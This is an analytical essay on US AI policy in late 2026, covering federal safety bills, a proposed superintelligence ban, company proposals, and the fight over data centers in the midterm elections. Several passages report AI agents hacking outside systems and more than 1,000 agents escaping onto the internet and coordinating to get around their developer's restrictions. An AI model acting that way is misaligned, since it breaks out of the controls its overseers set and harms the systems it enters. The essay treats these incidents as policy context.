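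The White House offered a voluntary alternative. On September 29, AI executives signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding". Nobody can sue to enforce a moral commitment, and companies had made similar promises before.

A day later, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan for a second bill, which would make companies liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. "At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said. The hearing about "rogue" agents led him to blame the manufacturer, although Luccioni and LaCroix worry that the word "rogue" takes the blame off companies.

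Hawley's bill would also apply criminal hacking laws to AI companies and to users who commit crimes with agents. The law professor Paul Ohm warned the senators that such laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers without anyone intending it, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. Ohm recommended strict liability, which would make a developer pay for the damage regardless of fault.

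### A ban that might cover today's models

The boldest bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Their September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It quotes messages including "We should obey collective".

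The incident was real and is a good reason to want better controls. But the quotations encourage readers to imagine a group of conspirators, even though a model that learned to write from human text will produce dramatic phrases. The release also moves quickly from AI's role in creating new viruses to bioweapons that could kill tens of millions. The best-known viruses that scientists have designed with AI infect only bacteria. They show that the technique works, but several difficult steps separate them from a human epidemic.

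*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people who use the word mean AI far more capable than the best humans. Matching people at many tasks is a much lower standard, which some of today's models arguably meet.

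The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly speed up AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) uses the sponsors' own words to argue that the bill would ban existing AI. When they announced the finished bill, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, today's models already have two of the banned traits. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and its criminal penalties cover reckless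 as well as deliberate violations. An individual could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

This criticism of the bill's text seems right. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop current frontier development, since the bill also pauses advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. But the ban on precursor traits would remain after the pause ended, and if nearly every frontier model already has one of those traits, hardly any would be allowed even then. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let some models comply, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to deceive from a model that can write fiction.

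Even some people who want strict rules did not endorse the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But several employees of leading AI companies did endorse it, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. These employees presumably know what current models can do, so their support can't come from the kind of confusion that makes people think chatbots recite stored answers.

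In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. Casar thought it might attract some Republicans. The bill would need to define the term, since the September bill uses it once without explaining it. Defining it would be difficult because programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. A law could instead limit how much of the work AI does without human review, but inspectors would need access to the companies to check compliance.

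### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

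The draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune would have let the government block a model's release, and the company would have had to go to court to undo the decision, whereas Anthropic's would have required the government to go to court first. The difference could matter if testers found that a model could probably help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody had yet tried. The risk would be serious, but a judge might not call it imminent, and under Anthropic's draft the company could release the model while the case continued.

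Dario Amodei's proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed in November and went further. It called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each new model would otherwise take 120 days to build, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 180–210 days. The delay would be useful only if someone tested the model during that time and could act on the results.

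The table compares five of the federal proposals as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty or power to stop a model | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Computing power used | Join a federal testing program before deployment | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Both parties | No vote |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Most advanced capabilities | Design models to prevent catastrophe | Federal government, details unsettled | Block on release, open to challenge in court | Both parties | Talks stalled in September |
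| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence or any one precursor trait | Don't build, possess, fund or deploy it | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | A Democrat and an independent | No vote |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Safety evaluation | Federal government, through the courts | Block only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | None; a company draft | Under revision |
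| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers | Risk assessment, outside testing, a wait between models | Federal government | Block on risky training | None; an executive's proposal | Not yet a bill |

Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends lapse, so the two that members have introduced will need new versions in January.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Anthropic's leaked draft fits a more ordinary explanation, that the company wants one acceptable federal rule instead of several state rules it can't predict. The draft was reportedly weaker than the main bill already proposed. If Anthropic had been trying to use fear to burden smaller rivals with paperwork, one would expect its draft to be stricter than the existing bills.

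### Did alarm bring stronger rules?

The alarm of September 2026 led to stronger proposals in Congress, one of them too broad to work as written, but no law. Congress hadn't passed a law on catastrophic AI risk in the quiet years before then either, so the publicity can't have caused the deadlock, though it might have made it harder to end. The lack of a law is therefore weaker support than it appears for people who warned that publicity would lead to deadlock.

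The test was also short, because legislators had only a few weeks between the employees' warnings and the election recess. The recombinant DNA guidelines were easier to make because they did not need Congress, yet they came out almost two years after scientists first called for a pause. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had everyone's attention and several policies were ready, but the politics were unfavorable because the president and the Speaker both opposed acting.

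The evidence on party conflict is mixed, and Congress held no vote on a safety bill that would show how the parties divide. Most of the bills had sponsors from both parties. The exception was Sanders and Casar's bill, which was also the most drastic. The mild Stop Rogue AI Act, which asks a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines, came from a Democrat and a Republican, according to Common Dreams. At Hawley's hearing, the Democrats focused on mandatory standards, while most of the Republicans stressed competition with China. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar split over methods among state legislators.

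Hawley broke with Trump, and Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. At least in September, Republicans were divided among themselves over AI, and the debate had not yet split along party lines.

The strongest rules to become law came from two states that Democrats control, at a time when the public was much less alarmed about AI than it was in 2026. Both laws were milder than the bills their sponsors started with. Advocates of public pressure can argue that bills get weakened when voters aren't paying attention, while their critics can argue that passing two modest laws is better than proposing a dozen bills that fail.

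### Opinion, incidents and lobbying

Public opinion had favored regulation for some time before September, so public fear doesn't explain everything that happened that month. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, polled likely voters in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. It found that 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans (Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed roughly this kind of review nine months earlier, and Congress had ignored their proposal.

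In a late September poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The two questions are too different to show a change in opinion, but the results suggest that majority support is not enough to pass a safety law, since Congress had not passed one by the summer.

Incidents seem to have mattered more to what legislators proposed. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on September 3, several days before the employees' warnings made headlines, and cited the runaway agents as a main reason. Hawley's liability bill was a direct response to the hacking. Politicians like to say they are responding to events rather than polls, so their explanations aren't conclusive, but the timing supports them. The incidents did not change the people who decide which bills get a vote.

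Lobbying most clearly influenced the details of the bills. SB 1047 lost its perjury clause and the RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases after companies objected, with no sign that the public had asked for either change. Its influence is harder to see in Congress, because the companies wanted different things and several of their leaders were publicly asking for regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call in late September that the company had held dozens of recent meetings about AI safety with members of both parties, but nobody outside those meetings knows whether it asked for a stronger or weaker bill.

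Elections can also change a bill without anyone changing their mind about AI. Trahan called for protecting stronger state laws 16 days after Democrats won the House. She had spent months defending a version of the bill that would have blocked such laws, presumably because she needed Republican votes to pass anything. The election gave her more bargaining power, partly because of voters who were concerned about grocery prices.

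## Data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

The November election gave Democrats more influence over frontier AI policy and also brought the largest mobilization over AI so far. The mobilization mainly targeted data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models and also run much of the rest of the internet. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests about data centers, and opponents of development won 40.

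### What the local votes decided

Most of these victories had legal force. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, describes the contests, and the 40 that went against data centers break down like this:

| What the opponents won | Contests |
|---|---|
| A full ban | 5 |
| A partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules, public votes on projects, or financial guarantees | 5 |
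| Defeat of a rezoning or another step toward construction | 6 |
| A non-binding vote | 9 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

A side that gets 60% of the vote in every town wins every town, so a record of 40 to 1 doesn't mean that voters were nearly unanimous. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. A near sweep is therefore about what one would expect if these places resembled the rest of the country. Their residents may have been more hostile than average, since a question like this tends to reach the ballot where people have already organized. The contests were also clustered. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared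 across 10 states*), and four of those concerned land in a single town.

### Why only 1% of voters named AI

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, last among the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an October NBC News poll, 3% called data centers the most important issue facing the country (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

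These results are consistent because each measured something different. Imagine a Republican in Conneaut, Ohio, which voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. She worries most about the cost of living, partly because she expects a data center to raise her power bill. She votes for the ban and for the Republican candidate for Senate. If a pollster asks for the one thing that drove her vote, she says prices. If an exit pollster asks how much data centers mattered, she says they were a major factor. In the local count, her vote for the ban is a vote against development.

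CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A local ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without voting against their party.

Data centers could therefore be unpopular nearly everywhere without deciding many races for Congress. Democrats did run ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a count quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. An exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate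 group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026), but Climate Power, the group that publicized it, campaigns on climate and had an interest in that result.

Democrats who led with data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis on X that Reason cites. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue didn't set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more willing to try a new message.

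Newsweek found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favorable to the AI industry, but it gives no comparable figure for the Republicans who won. The finding would be good evidence of a backlash if far fewer of the winners had such records. Democrats won in so many places, and Trump was unpopular on so many subjects, that AI may have contributed little to these defeats.

### Do data centers raise power bills?

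The claim that data centers use a lot of electricity is accurate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they used 4.4% of U.S. electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, and that their share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

The claim that data centers raise household bills is true in some places. The best evidence comes from PJM, the company that runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including nearly all of Ohio. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Those payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the $14.7 billion total without existing and expected data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of it to them.

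An Ohio voter who blamed data centers for part of a higher electricity bill was probably right. If homes paid a little over a third of the $9.3 billion, in line with their share of electricity use, they would have paid about $3.4 billion, or an average of around $10 a month across some 27 million households.

The claim is exaggerated as an explanation of rising prices nationwide, at least for the years before that jump. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that average electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. States where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of poles and wires over more sales. Old equipment, wildfires in California and the price of natural gas explained much of the increase where prices rose quickly.

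New demand can lower bills when a grid has spare capacity and raise them when new plants and lines have to be built. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, may be moving from the first situation to the second. The state legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs at the time, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

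### Do data centers use up the water?

The accuracy of claims about water depends even more on location. Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water. Others use sealed systems that need much less water but usually more electricity, so a town that insists on saving water may increase demand for electricity.

Nationally, the claim that data centers are draining the water supply is a misconception. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. Public water systems supplied about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so at that rate a year of cooling used less than half a day's supply. Generating electricity for data centers consumed about twelve times as much water, but much of it was consumed far from the data centers.

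Data centers can still cause a serious water problem for a single town. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, which residents learned only after a newspaper fought for the records. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day, enough for nearly 1,700 families at the Environmental Protection Agency's average of about 300 gallons each. But Virginia's auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building.

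The popular claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email is exaggerated for ordinary requests to current systems. It comes from a 2024 estimate by the *Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, that GPT-4 used 519 milliliters to write a 100-word email. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.26 milliliters. Google has an interest in reporting a low number and left out the water that power plants use, but that omission can't account for a 2,000-fold difference.

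Reason calls the turn against data centers a "moral panic". The speed of the change and the false claims about water fit that label, but a household that pays $10 more a month has a real grievance. Some of the opposition had little to do with water or household bills. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. The law professor Nathaniel Persily thought that broader worries about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, but he cautioned against dismissing their objections as irrational.

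### What environmental messages do to support for regulation

Worries about AI may affect how people see data centers, and views of data centers may also affect how people see AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the second possibility with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some participants read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, such as saving energy in buildings. Others read about its environmental harms, including a comparison between AI's energy use and that of whole countries. A control group read nothing. Each text named either a scientist or a news outlet as its source, but the choice of source made almost no difference.

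The table shows how far each kind of text moved average answers, in points on the study's rating scales. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Question | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
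| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Plans to use AI in future | −0.6* | −9.3 |

The texts changed beliefs about the environment far more than they changed support for regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, support for regulation already averaged about 42 in the control group, so people were fairly supportive to begin with, and the negative text made them slightly more so. This result is also less certain than it looks, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for a change in the predicted direction. That is legitimate because they registered the prediction in advance, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 11 points.

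The result that matters more for catastrophic risk is that participants became noticeably more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general after reading about energy and emissions. This is some evidence that a campaign against data centers could make people more receptive to other warnings about AI. But the experiment measured policy support only for environmental rules, so it is unknown whether the same texts would raise support for testing frontier models. The texts also didn't mention local data centers or power bills, which dominated the campaigns.

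People who read any of the texts also rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because they discovered how little they knew. Opinions that a paragraph can change this much are probably not very firm, so campaigners on either side could still sway them.

### Who spent money on the campaign

Most of the organized money came through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but can't coordinate with them. Gage counts $72.3 million from groups focused on AI, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker. The table compares the main groups, based on Gage's account.

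| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light rules and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
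| Tomorrow Together | Democratic organizers, including a veteran of the Harris campaign | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI employees and teachers' unions | Make AI money politically toxic | All five of its targets lost |

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Counts of that spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

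Tomorrow Together ran the clearest test of AI as a campaign issue. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's $4 million of ads against four Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked them for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws, because the group's own polling found that blocking these laws worried voters more than data centers did. All four Republicans lost. They had voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws, though like Marjorie Taylor Greene, they may not have known the clause was in it.

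The two groups' perfect records are weaker evidence of their influence than they look. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their 11 victories involved only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing toward Democrats. That swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, so his race is better evidence of influence than the other nine, though it is only one race.

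Party also seems to explain the other records better than AI policy does. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, and the industry's spending succeeded there because it supported the Democrat.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary. The industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in June against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First did help elect Scott Wiener to the House. Wiener wrote the frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, which is unusual experience for a House member.

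### What the new Congress may do

The law firm WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, with some races still undecided (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Democrats would need at least five Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. In practice, Trump would still have to sign a frontier AI bill.

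Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, nevertheless expects Congress to pass an AI bill in the first few months of 2027. He predicts it will be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and less preemption of state laws. He reasons that Democrats need fewer Republican votes, that the industry's campaign money now looks less frightening, and that Trump hates losing and might change course. The first reason is sound. The industry's candidates lost in a year when most Republicans in close races lost, so the second may rest on a misreading, but it could still influence politicians. The third is a guess about an unpredictable man, as Hashim admits.

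Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas on how federal agencies handle AI, along with closer scrutiny of how frontier developers test models before release. These investigations could matter a good deal if they turned up internal test results as damaging as the emails in Senator Levin's hearing on Goldman Sachs. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress. The scrutiny may lead some companies to keep their commitments more reliably and others to make fewer of them.

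Politicians in both parties now want to claim the issue. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Spicer (2026) argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans should write Trump's September accord with AI executives into law. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord is voluntary. A law that repeated its promises without adding penalties would be largely symbolic.

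### A coalition for safety law, or a diversion from it

Optimists about this mobilization think anger over data centers can build a coalition that also passes safety law. The best precedent is the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when people who cared about children and musicians helped save the laws on catastrophic risk. Tomorrow Together's ads extended that approach by making preemption a political liability for House members. Cygnal's poll also supports the optimists' view. Voters who had barely considered AI when choosing a candidate still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

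Pessimists can answer that Congress could satisfy most of these voters without regulating frontier AI. If a law made data centers pay for their own power lines and limited their water use, the voter in Conneaut would get what she wanted, and the company could still train any model there. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect pressure on Democrats to pass policies that people feel in their daily lives. Voters would notice a lower power bill, but they wouldn't notice if a safety law prevented a catastrophe.

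Data centers could also bring party conflict into safety policy. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1, for AI skeptics, to 5, for AI boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Most Republican voters oppose having a data center near them, so Republican members may move toward their voters' position. Until they do, a safety campaign that also opposes data centers would tie itself to the AI issue on which the parties in Congress are most divided.

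Some opponents of AI hope that blocking data centers will reduce the danger directly, since frontier models need enormous computing power. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity. But a company that can't build in one town can try another town or country, and it can give its most advanced models priority on the machines it already has. A delay would give regulators more time, but they would still have to use it to write and enforce rules.

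The election can't settle the dispute between the optimists and the pessimists, because no voter had to choose between a lower power bill and a safety rule for frontier models. Congress may face something like that choice in 2027. If Democrats agreed to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act in return for protecting households from higher electricity costs, the pessimists would be largely right. The optimists would have a strong case if groups that had won local bans helped stop such a deal or attended hearings to support mandatory testing.

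The passage of a frontier AI law would be weaker evidence than it seems, since Democrats might have passed one with these majorities even without protests against data centers. A fairer test would compare Republicans from districts that had fights over data centers with Republicans from similar districts that didn't. If more of the first group supported testing frontier models, local anger probably contributed to that support. State legislatures offer another comparison, since Democrats there could pass versions of SB 53 or only rules on siting and power bills. They now control at least 50 of the 99 chambers, including several they just won in states such as Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin.

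Before any of these votes, pollsters could tell a random half of a sample that data centers will pay for all their own electricity and water, then ask everyone whether they support mandatory testing of frontier models. If support was much lower in the half told this, the safety campaign could lose many of its new allies if a law on power bills passed.
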